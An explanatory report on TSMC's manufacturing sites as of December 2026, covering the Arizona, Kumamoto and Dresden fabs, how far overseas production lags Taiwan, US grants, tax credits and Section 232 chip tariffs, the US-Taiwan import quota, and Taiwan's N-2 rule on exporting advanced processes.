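TSMC does its process research, the work of developing the next node, mainly in Hsinchu, in northern Taiwan. Wei explained in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company gives its newest node priority on land in Taiwan because the fabs and the researchers have to work closely together while production grows. Fortune (2025) reports that 10,000 employees were working on a future 1 nm process. TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona but hasn't said when it will open. In Japan it has a packaging research centre at Tsukuba,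 near Tokyo and far from Kumamoto. If TSMC lost its researchers in Taiwan, its fabs abroad could in principle keep making existing chips, but they would have no newer process to move to.

Suppliers are harder to count. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* lists more than 70 semiconductor expansions in the state since 2020, worth over $314 billion. TSMC's plans probably make up $265 billion of that, which would leave about $49 billion for everyone else, including Intel. Kumamoto and Dresden started with a stronger supplier base. Tokyo Electron builds coating machines in Kumamoto prefecture, and Sony makes image sensors next door to TSMC's fab. Around Dresden, Infineon, Bosch and GlobalFoundries already had fabs, served by chemical suppliers and a maker of masks, the plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of a chip. Nanjing and Shanghai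 also have many suppliers nearby, mostly for older processes.

### TSMC's sites in December 2026

TSMC rarely publishes the capacity of individual fabs, so most of the capacities below are targets the company gave when it announced each project. Actual output may differ a good deal. The 3 nm figure for Taiwan is the company-wide target that IDC reported in March.

| Site | Node | Volume production | Planned wafers a month | Status |
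|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | Since Q4 2025 | Not published | Output growing quickly |
| Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm | Since Q4 2022 | 165,000 | Two more fabs due in the first halves of 2027 and 2028 |
| Central Taiwan | A14 (1.4 nm) | 2028 | Not published | Under construction |
| Arizona, fab 1 | 4 nm | Since Q4 2024 | 20,000 | In production |
| Arizona, fab 2 | 3 nm | Q3 2027 | About 50,000 together with fab 1 | Installing machines |
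| Arizona, fab 3 | 2 nm and A16 (1.6 nm) | By the end of the decade | Not published | Under construction |
| Arizona, fabs 4 and 5 | 2 nm or newer | No date | Not published | Early construction |
| Kumamoto, fab 1 | 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm | Since late 2024 | 55,000 | In production |
| Kumamoto, fab 2 | 3 nm | 2028 | Not published | Under construction |
| Dresden | 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm | Late 2027 | 40,000 | Under construction |
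| Nanjing, China | 28 nm and 16 nm | Since 2018 | About 60,000 | In production |
| Shanghai, China | 110 nm and older | Since 2004 | Not comparable (smaller wafers) | In production |

The Taiwanese sites are also expanding the fastest. TSMC expects its annual capacity for the 2 nm family to more than double in 2027, and it added the second new 3 nm fab in Tainan to its plans only in October, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, the Chinese site Wallstreetcn's account of that month's earnings call. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* reports that the A14 complex in central Taiwan alone will cost $48.5 billion.

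### Arizona, from $12 billion to $265 billion

In May 2020 TSMC announced a single Arizona fab that would cost $12 billion and make 5 nm chips from 2024. It later upgraded the fab to 4 nm. In December 2022 it added a second fab and raised the total to about $40 billion, and in April 2024 a third fab brought it to $65 billion. In March 2025 TSMC added $100 billion, bringing the plan to $165 billion for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. TSMC and Taiwan's president attributed this increase to customer demand and denied that the Trump administration had pressed them, though American subsidies and tariffs also gave the company reasons to invest.

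In July 2026 TSMC added another $100 billion to its U.S. investment. The city of Phoenix describes this as four more fabs, but Wei told analysts there would probably be "four or more" and agreed that the number combined wafer fabs and packaging plants (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives a total of 12 facilities, a figure that also includes both types. Arizona may therefore end up with fewer than ten wafer fabs.

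The total is planned spending, and most of it has not yet been spent. TSMC's capital spending worldwide from 2021 to 2025 was $167 billion, well below what it now plans to spend in one state. When asked in July for a timetable, Wei said it would depend on the market.

On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab, on a new campus that brings its land in Phoenix to 2,000 acres, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). At the ceremony President Trump put the investment at $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters that the figure was still $265 billion, but the White House repeated the higher number in a release the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

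TSMC expects to make A14 chips in Phoenix eventually but has given no year for them and no production date for the fifth fab. AMD has said it will use A14 there for future products. AMD also plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors on the 2 nm process in Arizona, which gives the third fab a named customer. GeekRadar notes that EPYC is an existing product family moving to a new location.

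### Texas, Kumamoto and Dresden

TSMC has started to consider sites outside Arizona. In October Wei confirmed that a team was assessing Texas, and in November an application for local tax breaks revealed more details. Downing (2026), in *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*, describes a plant in Brazos County that would make chips at 2 nm or newer from 2031. The application includes $14 billion of tools and equipment, most of it budgeted for 2030, and a mask shop inside the fab, so the site would produce at least one important input itself. The application doesn't commit TSMC to building the plant. Wei also said that TSMC was discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk's companies are planning in a neighbouring county, but only if TSMC ran it.

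The largest change of plan outside the United States is in Kumamoto, Japan. TSMC co-owns its business there with Japanese partners, including Sony, and the Japanese government subsidises it. In 2024 the partners planned to make 6 nm and 7 nm chips in the second fab from the end of 2027, about nine years after TSMC introduced 7 nm in Taiwan. In April 2026 TSMC said the fab would instead make 3 nm chips from 2028, five to six years after Taiwan. AI customers want more 3 nm chips than TSMC can supply, and Japan will get a much more valuable plant as a result. The first fab will keep making older chips, especially image sensors.

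Nothing similar has happened in Dresden. TSMC is building a fab there with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, three European companies that sell chips to carmakers and industrial firms, according to TSMC's *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab* (2024). They mostly need chips made on 12 nm and older processes. The fab will give European carmakers a nearby source of such chips, but none of the processes TSMC has announced for it could make a modern AI accelerator.

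### How far Arizona is behind Taiwan

The lag for each node is the time between the start of volume production in Taiwan and the start in Arizona. For 3 nm, the lag is 19 quarters, or four and three-quarter years, from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2027.

| Node | Taiwan | Arizona | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | Around the end of 2021 | Q4 2024 | About 3 years |
| 3 nm | Q4 2022 | Q3 2027 (target) | 4¾ years |
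| 2 nm | Q4 2025 | By the end of the decade (target) | Up to 4 or 5 years |

The start of 4 nm production in Taiwan is the least certain date. Phones with TSMC's first 4 nm processor, MediaTek's Dimensity 9000, went on sale in early 2022, and the chips take months to make, so production must have started around the end of 2021. The range of dates for 2 nm depends on whether the decade ends with 2029 or 2030.

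On these dates, Arizona's lag isn't shrinking. It grew by almost two years between 4 nm and 3 nm, and the official target for 2 nm would reduce it slightly at best. The 4 nm figure also slightly understates the lag, because 4 nm is a refinement of the 5 nm process that TSMC introduced in the second quarter of 2020. Measured from then, Arizona was four and a half years behind, so the lag has stayed between four and five years for each generation.

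Arizona's lag behind Taiwan could still shrink. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC expected to start moving machines into the second fab in the fourth quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. The second fab should need about three quarters to reach volume production. If the third fab took the same time, it would start making 2 nm chips in the second quarter of 2028, two and a half years after Taiwan did.

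That is a guess from one interval, and TSMC hasn't promised any such date. A more difficult process might take the fab longer, and Taiwan's N-2 rule, which requires overseas fabs to stay at least two generations behind those at home, might delay the start. But the machines are due early enough that a start well before the end of the decade looks realistic.

### How earlier schedules turned out

TSMC's first Arizona fab began production in the fourth quarter of 2024, within the original target year. In July 2023 TSMC had postponed the start to 2025 because it lacked skilled workers to install the equipment, but it then recovered most of the delay. Construction began in the spring of 2021, so the fab took about three and a half years to reach production. TechPowerUp puts the time from groundbreaking to production at nearly five years, compared with about two in Taiwan, but the five-year figure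 seems to count from the project's announcement.

TSMC (2022) scheduled 3 nm production at its second Arizona fab for 2026. By 2024 the date had slipped to 2028, but in January 2026 the company moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports. In October TSMC narrowed the target to the third quarter of 2027. If it meets that target, production will start roughly a year later than planned in 2022.

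In Japan, TSMC's first Kumamoto fab started in late 2024, meeting the target the company had set three years earlier. The second will start later than originally planned but will use a far more advanced process.

These cases suggest that TSMC's dates are fairly reliable once a building is up and customers are waiting, and much less reliable before that. Recently, TSMC has mostly moved dates earlier, because AI demand has exceeded what it can make. If demand weakened, the fabs without a production date would be the easiest to postpone.

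### How much will be outside Taiwan by 2030?

TSMC says about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and newer chips will be in Arizona once it completes the fabs it has announced. It has not said what year that will be, though people often quote the figure as a forecast for 2030. When an analyst asked Wei in January how soon Arizona could reach 20% or 30%, he talked about strong demand and new land but gave no date. Even the earlier plan for six fabs had construction running past 2030.

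The figure also dates from before July 2026, when TSMC raised its planned spending in Arizona from $165 billion to $265 billion. The city of Phoenix still used it after the increase. The city may have reused an old number, or the share could have stayed the same because TSMC is building so much in Taiwan. In October the company said it would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, which puts 28% to 32% of the new plants overseas. In July, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, had counted 16 planned plants in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). The number of plants is only a rough guide to capacity, since fabs differ in size.

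Outside forecasts are hard to compare because they measure different things:

- Lien Hsien-ming, who heads the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, expects less than 15% of TSMC's advanced processes to be in the United States when Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026)). He was responding to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wants to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States.
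- TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28% of the world's advanced capacity by 2030, as SemiMedia reports. This includes other companies' American fabs, such as Intel's and Samsung's, so it isn't TSMC's share.
- In March 2025 TrendForce forecast that American fabs would provide 6% of TSMC's total output by 2035, with more than 80% still in Taiwan (SemiMedia's *TSMC expands US investment, Taiwan to retain over 80% capacity by 2030* (2025)). The total includes old nodes, which TSMC doesn't make in Arizona, and the forecast is older than the July 2026 expansion.

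The overseas share of TSMC's 2 nm and newer capacity seems most likely to be well below 30% in 2030. Wei says a node such as A14 takes five to seven years from development to high-volume production, so the fabs now under construction will largely determine what TSMC can make by then. Only one overseas fab, the third in Arizona, has a target for 2 nm production before the end of 2030. The overseas share of 3 nm capacity will be larger, because Arizona and Kumamoto are both due to be producing 3 nm chips by 2028.

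TSMC may still make none of its most advanced chips abroad in 2030. It plans to start volume production of A14 in Taiwan in 2028 and of two improved versions, A13 and A12, in 2029. By 2030, 2 nm will be an older process, and TSMC has not yet given a year for making A14 chips at any fab outside Taiwan.

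## US subsidies, tariffs and import quotas for chip factories

While TSMC raised its planned spending in Arizona from $12 billion to $265 billion, the US government changed how it tries to get chipmakers to build in the United States. The Biden administration mostly paid them to do so. The second Trump administration has enlarged the main tax credit and threatened to put tariffs on chips sold in the country by companies that don't build there.

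A subsidy lowers the cost of an American fab, which helps even if the fab exports its chips. A tariff matters only for chips that enter the United States. It makes chips from a Taiwanese fab more expensive for American buyers, but it does not lower the cost of building in Arizona, and could raise it if it also covers imported machines.

### Grants, loans and the tax credit

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to cover grants and the cost of loans for chip factories. Officials negotiated each award separately and agreed to pay in instalments as the company reached milestones, such as finishing a building or starting production. TSMC's final award of November 2024 offered $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for three factories that would cost $65 billion. Intel's award came to $7.9 billion in grants, Micron's to about $6.2 billion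 and Samsung's to $4.7 billion. Recipients had to accept limits on expanding in China.

The grant covered about 10% of what TSMC then planned to spend. The loans were worth less to TSMC than the amount lent, because it has to repay them and gains only the interest it saves. That saving is limited because TSMC can borrow cheaply without government help.

The investment tax credit is worth much more than the grants, though politicians talk about it less. The 2022 law let a company subtract 25% of its qualifying spending on a chip fab or chipmaking equipment plant from its tax bill, and collect the difference in cash if the bill was too small. In July 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35% for facilities that enter service after 2025. If all the spending on a $20 billion fab qualifies, the credit at the new rate is $7 billion. A grant at TSMC's rate of 10% would add $2 billion. The credit is also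 easier to plan around, because a company that meets the legal conditions gets it without negotiating.

A company must begin construction by 31 December 2026 to claim the credit, a deadline Congress set in the 2022 law and left unchanged in 2025. The deadline may well be one reason TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab when it did, on 4 December. The Texas plant TSMC is considering would probably not qualify unless Congress extends the credit.

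### The government as shareholder

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with $5.7 billion of CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Intel's shareholders gave up about a tenth of the company for money the government had already awarded it. In return, the government dropped most of the conditions on the grants.

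A government stake is a weaker incentive to build than a grant, because the company has to give up shares in return. Intel accepted because it needed cash and hoped that a government shareholder would help it find customers. TSMC needs neither, and US officials indicated at the time that they would not seek shares in companies expanding their American investment. The Intel stake creates a conflict of interest, because the government now owns part of a TSMC competitor while deciding the tariff on TSMC's chips.

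### The 25% duty of January 2026

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds are a threat to national security. The president doesn't need a vote in Congress, and the government doesn't have to show unfair trade or economic injury, as the law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The department opened its chip investigation in April 2025 and delivered its report that December.

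President Trump acted on it in Proclamation 11002 of 14 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). According to the proclamation, the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had recommended an immediate 25% duty on "a very narrow category" of chips, followed by a broader tariff after trade negotiations ended.

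The category is narrow indeed. The duty applies only to processors within one of two bands, and to products that contain them. Each band combines a range of total processing performance, the measure that the November rule on overseas data centres also uses, with a range of memory bandwidth:

- performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

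The published specifications of four well-known accelerators show how few chips fit.

| Accelerator | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within a band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No; memory too slow |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | No; too fast |

Even an H200 escapes the duty if the importer declares one of seven uses in the United States:

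- data centres
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- start-ups
- consumer products such as games machines and cars
- civilian industry, such as factory robots
- the public sector

The commerce secretary can add others. White & Case point out that the instructions don't specify how an importer should prove the intended use.

American AI companies have therefore paid almost no duty. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the country largely duty-free in the first half of 2026. Hsiao attributes this to the data-centre exception, but the bands must account for much of it, because Blackwell servers fall outside them and would avoid the duty even without the exception. If Trump removed only the data-centre exception, American companies would start paying the duty on H200s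 and MI325Xs, but not on Nvidia's newer products unless he also widened the bands.

### Chips that pass through the United States

Such a narrow duty is obviously aimed at chips on their way to China. In December 2025, when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 there, he demanded 25% of the proceeds for the US government. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the administration chose an import duty.

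TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could ordinarily ship it to China without bringing it to the United States. But the export licence terms of January 2026 require an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. None of the tariff's seven exceptions covers chips that are only passing through, so Nvidia owes 25% of their value when they enter the country, or $25 million on a batch worth $100 million. After the test, Nvidia can send the chips on to China if it has a licence.

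Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later re-export, through a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out for covered chips. It also restricts the use of foreign trade zones, where companies can store or process goods before paying duty. Covered chips must enter these zones under a status that fixes their tariff treatment on arrival. The National Law Review therefore advises importers to plan for the duty and the licence as separate burdens.

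This part of the tariff is a charge for access to the Chinese market and does nothing to bring a factory to America. It raises money only while chips are sold in China, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 there.

### Has the second phase arrived?

The broad tariff that could affect where TSMC builds its factories has not come into force. On 26 November 2026, Taiwan's cabinet said that Washington had not yet issued its Section 232 tariff on semiconductors and products derived from them, according to 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026).

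The proclamation required Lutnick and the US trade representative to update the president on negotiations by 14 April. Section 232 allows the president to take other action if 180 days pass without an agreement, and that period ended on 13 July. Lutnick also had to give the president a review of the data-centre chip market by 1 July, and the administration had still not published it in late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

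Officials have described the plan mostly in interviews. Lutnick told CNBC on 2 September that "if you build here, you don't pay" (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). Politico had reported a week earlier that one option would set separate rates and quotas for each country, and that another would extend the tariff to laptops, games consoles and servers. The extension matters because most advanced chips reach the United States inside finished products. A tariff on loose chips alone would miss them and would give manufacturers a reason to assemble servers abroad.

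The proclamation pairs the broad tariff with an offset programme that would give better treatment to companies that invest in American chip production. The programme might resemble the exemptions in the US tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for silicon wafers. Trump set that tariff at 15% for all countries from 4 December 2026, with exemptions for chip-related firms that invest in the United States, as Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*.

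### The deal with Taiwan

Taiwan has tried to secure its exemption in advance. On 15 January 2026, a day after the proclamation, the unofficial embassies of Taiwan and the United States signed a memorandum on trade and investment. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees.

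The direct investment and credit guarantees don't add up to $500 billion of factories, because a credit guarantee is only a promise to cover a lender's losses if the borrower fails to repay. The guarantees cost Taiwan little unless companies default. They will probably matter most to smaller suppliers of chemicals, parts and packaging, which can't borrow as easily as TSMC. It is also unclear how much of the $250 billion in direct investment is additional. TSMC had already planned $165 billion in Arizona before the deal, and it pledged another $100 billion six months afterwards. In September Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce a further $20 billion to $30 billion within days, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026).

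A broader trade agreement followed in February. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes a general tariff of 15% on Taiwanese goods in return for Taiwan removing or reducing 99% of its own tariff barriers. Taiwan also plans to buy $44.4 billion of American gas and oil, $15.2 billion of aircraft and engines, and $25.2 billion of power and other equipment by 2029. On chips, the agreement refers to the preferential treatment promised in the memorandum.

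That same month the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the general tariff. The ruling did not affect Section 232, so the chip terms remained in place. To replace the lost tariffs, the administration opened investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties in response to unfair foreign practices. On 25 November USTR (2026) announced findings against 14 economies for excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed duties of up to 15% on Taiwanese goods, with semiconductors among the exemptions, as 張 (2026) reports in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15%*.

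The complaints against Taiwan covered state-backed research, industrial clusters and financing for favoured industries. This is awkward for Washington, because the memorandum calls for Taiwan to finance industrial clusters in the United States with state-backed credit.

Taiwan's legislature, where opposition parties have a majority, has not yet begun reviewing the agreement. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the negotiations, said on 26 November that the cabinet would submit the agreement and the memorandum together only after the United States had finished the Section 301 process, as 謝莉慧 (2026) reported for Newtalk. The US hearing starts on 25 January 2027, so the review is unlikely to begin before February.

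The chip terms were incomplete when the two sides signed the memorandum. In June Cheng was still negotiating the duty-free quota and a list of exempt products, and until both were settled wanted the American tariff to come "the later the better", according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). Taiwan's cabinet argues that the memorandum already guarantees Taiwan the best available treatment on chips. It can cite the promised preferences that Washington has applied since May in other sectors, including car parts and wood.

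### How the import quota works

The memorandum ties a Taiwanese company's duty-free chip imports to its American capacity. While the company builds a fab, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. It pays a reduced rate on imports above that limit. Once the fab is finished, the company may import up to 1.5 times its new capacity duty-free.

Let C be the company's new American capacity, and assume it runs the fab at full capacity and sells all the output in the United States. The amount it can sell there without duty is then

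during construction: 2.5 × C

after completion: C + 1.5 × C = 2.5 × C

The total stays the same when the fab opens, because American chips replace some of the imports. If the company sells S units in the United States, it avoids the duty completely when 2.5 × C is at least S, which means C must be at least 40% of S. The table shows this for a company that sells 100 units.

| New US capacity | Duty-free during construction | Duty-free after completion | Units that pay duty |
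|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 imported | 40 made, 60 imported | 0 |
| 20 | 50 imported | 20 made, 30 imported | 50 |
| 10 | 25 imported | 10 made, 15 imported | 75 |

The quota gives a company a much stronger reason to build than a plain tariff would, until its American capacity reaches 40% of its American sales. Suppose the second phase sets a 25% tariff that applies in full to all imports above the quota. Under a plain tariff, a company that moves one unit of production to America saves the duty on that unit, or 25% of its price. Under the quota it saves the duty on 2.5 units, or 62.5% of the price of one, though the reduced rate during construction would make the saving smaller. Once the company reaches 40%, building another fab saves it no more duty.

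TSMC plans to make about 50,000 wafers a month in its first two Arizona fabs. If all of that counted as new capacity, it would exempt sales of 125,000 wafers a month. By comparison, TSMC's worldwide target for its 3 nm process is 165,000 wafers a month. Nobody outside the company knows how many of its wafers end up in the United States, but with three more fabs under construction, TSMC could plausibly be exempt on most or all of them.

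The published terms don't specify the quota's unit of measurement, and the choice of unit could change this result. If officials count wafers, a company could build a fab for cheap, simple chips in America and use the quota to import expensive ones, whereas counting dollars would require it to make valuable chips there too.

Officials also have to decide who may use the quota. TSMC sells its processors to Nvidia, and a contract manufacturer may put them into servers in Taiwan or Mexico before anyone imports them. The quota would be of little use to TSMC's customers unless it still covered the chips after those sales. Counting planned capacity toward the quota could also let a company import chips duty-free for years based on a fab that it then delays or cancels. The allowance lasts only for an "approved construction period", so this risk depends largely on how strictly officials approve that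 period.

### Forty per cent of what?

In September 2025 Lutnick publicly proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan supply the other half. Cheng replied that Taiwan would not agree to this. In January 2026 Lutnick said the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain to America during Trump's term. Cheng called this "impossible" the following month, arguing that an industry built up over decades can't simply be relocated.

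The quota's 40% is a share of what one company sells in the United States, while the 40% Lutnick gave in January was a share of Taiwan's whole industry, including the chips it sells elsewhere. A company that sold a quarter of its output in the United States, roughly the American share of world chip consumption, would need to make only 10% of its total output there to escape the duty (40% of 25%). If it sold 60% there, it would need to make 24%. TSMC's figure is probably well above a quarter, because American companies buy so many AI chips, but the quota would still require much less than Lutnick asked for.

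Taiwan could therefore accept the quota and reject the 40% demand without contradicting itself. The September 2025 demand is closer to the quota because it also concerned chips that Americans use. But it was a target for the United States as a whole, which Intel, Samsung and Micron would also help to meet with their American fabs.

### The terms for Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea negotiated protection against the chip tariff before Taiwan did, and neither has a published quota. Japan's September 2025 agreement, which came with a promise of $550 billion in investment, guarantees that the tariff on its chips will be no higher than any other country's. The European Union's rate is capped at 15%, so Japan's should be at most 15% too. The tariff investigation also covers chipmaking equipment, which matters more to Japan than chips do, because Tokyo Electron and smaller Japanese toolmakers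 sell machines to American fabs.

South Korea promised $350 billion, and in a joint fact sheet of November 2025 the United States said it would offer Korean chips terms no less favourable than those in any later deal with a partner whose chip trade is at least as large as Korea's. Only Taiwan really fits that description. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said in September 2026 that talks were continuing on the understanding that Korea would not be at a disadvantage to its competitors, and that Washington had given no date for the tariff, according to The Korea Times' *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged* (2026).

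A quota on the same terms as Taiwan's may not help South Korea as much. Samsung has fabs in Texas, so it would benefit from a quota based on American capacity. SK Hynix is building a packaging plant in Indiana but makes its memory wafers in Asia. If only wafer capacity counts, it would get no duty-free imports, even though its memory goes into accelerators that American companies badly need. In that case, South Korea would do better to ask for a low tariff rate.

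### Would a broad tariff work?

Supporters of the tariff threats can point to the investments that chipmakers have promised since Trump began making them. TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in March 2025, without a new grant, soon after Trump had talked of tariffs on Taiwanese chips. In August 2025 he announced a 100% tariff that would exempt companies building in America. Taiwan signed the memorandum five months later, and TSMC added a second $100 billion in July 2026. These commitments cost the Treasury little in new grants compared with the CHIPS Act.

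The timing of TSMC's 2025 increase is consistent with a response to tariff threats, but the company attributed it to customer demand. TSMC also received subsidies. If all of the first $100 billion qualified for the 35% tax credit, the government would return $35 billion of it, more than five times TSMC's original grant. The threat of tariffs probably had some effect on how much TSMC announced and when, but the evidence doesn't allow that effect to be separated from those of demand and the credit.

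A tariff is also a less dependable reason to build than either subsidy. A fab begun in December 2026 and built at the pace of TSMC's first Arizona fab would open in mid-2030, well after Trump's term ends, and would need many more years to pay for itself. The next president could cancel the tariff by proclamation. Supporters reasonably answer that President Biden kept most of Trump's China tariffs and replaced some of Trump's steel tariffs with quotas, so companies can't count on a new president to restore free trade.

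Opponents worry mainly about the cost to AI. In June 2026 the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated that applying the 25% duty to data centres would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. Stan reports that companies would cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association's members buy a large share of the world's accelerators, so they have an interest in a high estimate.

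As a rough check, a 25% duty on the $143.2 billion of processing units imported in the first half of 2026 would have come to $35.8 billion, or about $72 billion over a full year. The association's figure is therefore plausible in size if the duty covers nearly all these machines and buyers keep importing at the same rate. The duty would be a heavy cost to AI companies, but the country as a whole would lose less, because the money would go to the US Treasury, which could spend it or cut other taxes.

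In the first years, companies could do little to avoid the duty by buying American-made chips, because TSMC's advanced packaging is still in Taiwan and the Arizona fabs can't make nearly enough processors. A broad tariff could also raise the cost of those fabs. ASML's Dutch-made EUV machines cost roughly $200 million or more each, so a 15% duty would add at least $30 million per machine. The offset programme could exempt such machines, and taxing them would make little sense.

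Much of the predicted damage depends on how the administration combines the tariff with the quotas. If TSMC's quota covers most of its American sales and its customers can use it, the duty on processors could be small. The duty on memory might then be the larger expense, because SK Hynix has no American wafer fab that would qualify it for an exemption. If the administration taxes whole servers without crediting the exempt chips inside, the cost could be much closer to the association's estimate.

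## How Taiwan, Japan and South Korea decide where their firms build

American subsidies and tariffs influence where a chipmaker wants to build, but it may also need its own government's permission to build abroad. Taiwan's government wants TSMC to keep its newest process at home, and South Korea's wants to protect its companies' lead in memory. Both can use their laws to stop companies from taking technology abroad. Japan wants to regain the advanced production it lost decades ago. It has no authority over where TSMC builds, so it pays the company to build in Japan. It also funds a new Japanese company, Rapidus, to catch up in advanced chipmaking.

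### Taiwan's N-2 rule

Under "N-2", TSMC's fabs abroad may use only processes at least two generations older than N, the newest process it runs in Taiwan. Taiwan has had some limit of this kind for years, mainly to protect its lead over China, but its officials keep describing it in different ways.

In January 2025, just after TSMC started making 4 nm chips in Arizona, J.W. Kuo, then economics minister, dismissed the two-generation limit. "Those were old-time rules. Times have changed," he said, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In March another minister, Liu Chin-ching, told the legislature that an "N-1" rule applied to TSMC's new American investment (TVBS News, *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment*, 2025). That rule would have let TSMC use a process abroad once it was one generation old. Premier Cho Jung-tai also confirmed N-1, according to TechSpot. Officials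 then returned to the two-generation limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*.

The current version, N-2, is an understanding between the government and TSMC. Wu Cheng-wen, head of the National Science and Technology Council, told legislators on 8 December 2026 that the government enforces N-2 but has never written it down. Cho called it a tacit understanding with the industry and said it had no timetable, according to 蕃新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026).

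### Does Arizona comply?

The answer depends on how officials count generations. Wu told the legislature that the next generation is roughly the current one multiplied by 0.7, so 1.4 nm follows 2 nm. Turned into a formula, his method gives

generations behind = ln(overseas node / newest node in Taiwan) / ln(1 / 0.7)

The table applies it to TSMC's plans, though the results are only as meaningful as the node names.

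| Overseas production | Newest node in Taiwan | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm in Arizona, Q4 2024 | 3 nm | 0.8 |
| 4 nm in Arizona, December 2026 | 2 nm | 1.9 |
| 3 nm in Arizona, Q3 2027 (target) | 2 nm | 1.1 |
| 3 nm in Arizona and Kumamoto, after A14 starts in 2028 | 1.4 nm | 2.1 |
| 2 nm in Arizona, after A14 starts | 1.4 nm | 1.0 |
| 2 nm in Arizona, after A12 starts in 2029 | 1.2 nm | 1.4 |

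TSMC's Arizona site complies with the rule today if a lag of 1.9 generations counts as two, but it will probably stop complying for a while in 2027. Wu argued that Taiwan will have moved on to 1.4 nm by the time Arizona makes 3 nm chips, and said 1.4 nm would begin in the second half of 2027. Wu may have meant trial production, because TSMC plans volume production of A14, its 1.4 nm process, only in 2028. If the rule compares volume production in both places, Arizona will be about one generation behind for at least a few months.

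The 2 nm chips planned for the third Arizona fab are a bigger problem. By Wu's method, TSMC would need a process of about 1 nm in Taiwan before it could make them abroad, and the newest process it has scheduled there through 2029 is A12, or 1.2 nm. A14 production in Arizona would have to wait for a 0.7 nm process in Taiwan. Wu's earlier forecast for 2 nm production in America doesn't fit this method. In November 2024, an opposition Kuomintang (KMT) legislator asked him whether it would begin three years after Taiwan, and he put the date at "more or less" 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to launch 2nm process in U.S. in 'more or less' 2028* (2024).

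Other officials have counted much more generously. Lin Fa-cheng, Wu's deputy, said that if TSMC developed a 1.2 nm or 1.4 nm process at home, it could use its 1.6 nm process abroad. He seems to count each new name in TSMC's catalogue as a generation. On that basis, 2 nm is already two generations behind A14 (2 nm, A16, A14), and the third Arizona fab could start as soon as A14 does. Lin also spoke of developing a process, which happens years before volume production. Tom's Hardware points out that the limit could mean a lag of two years or four, depending on how generations are counted.

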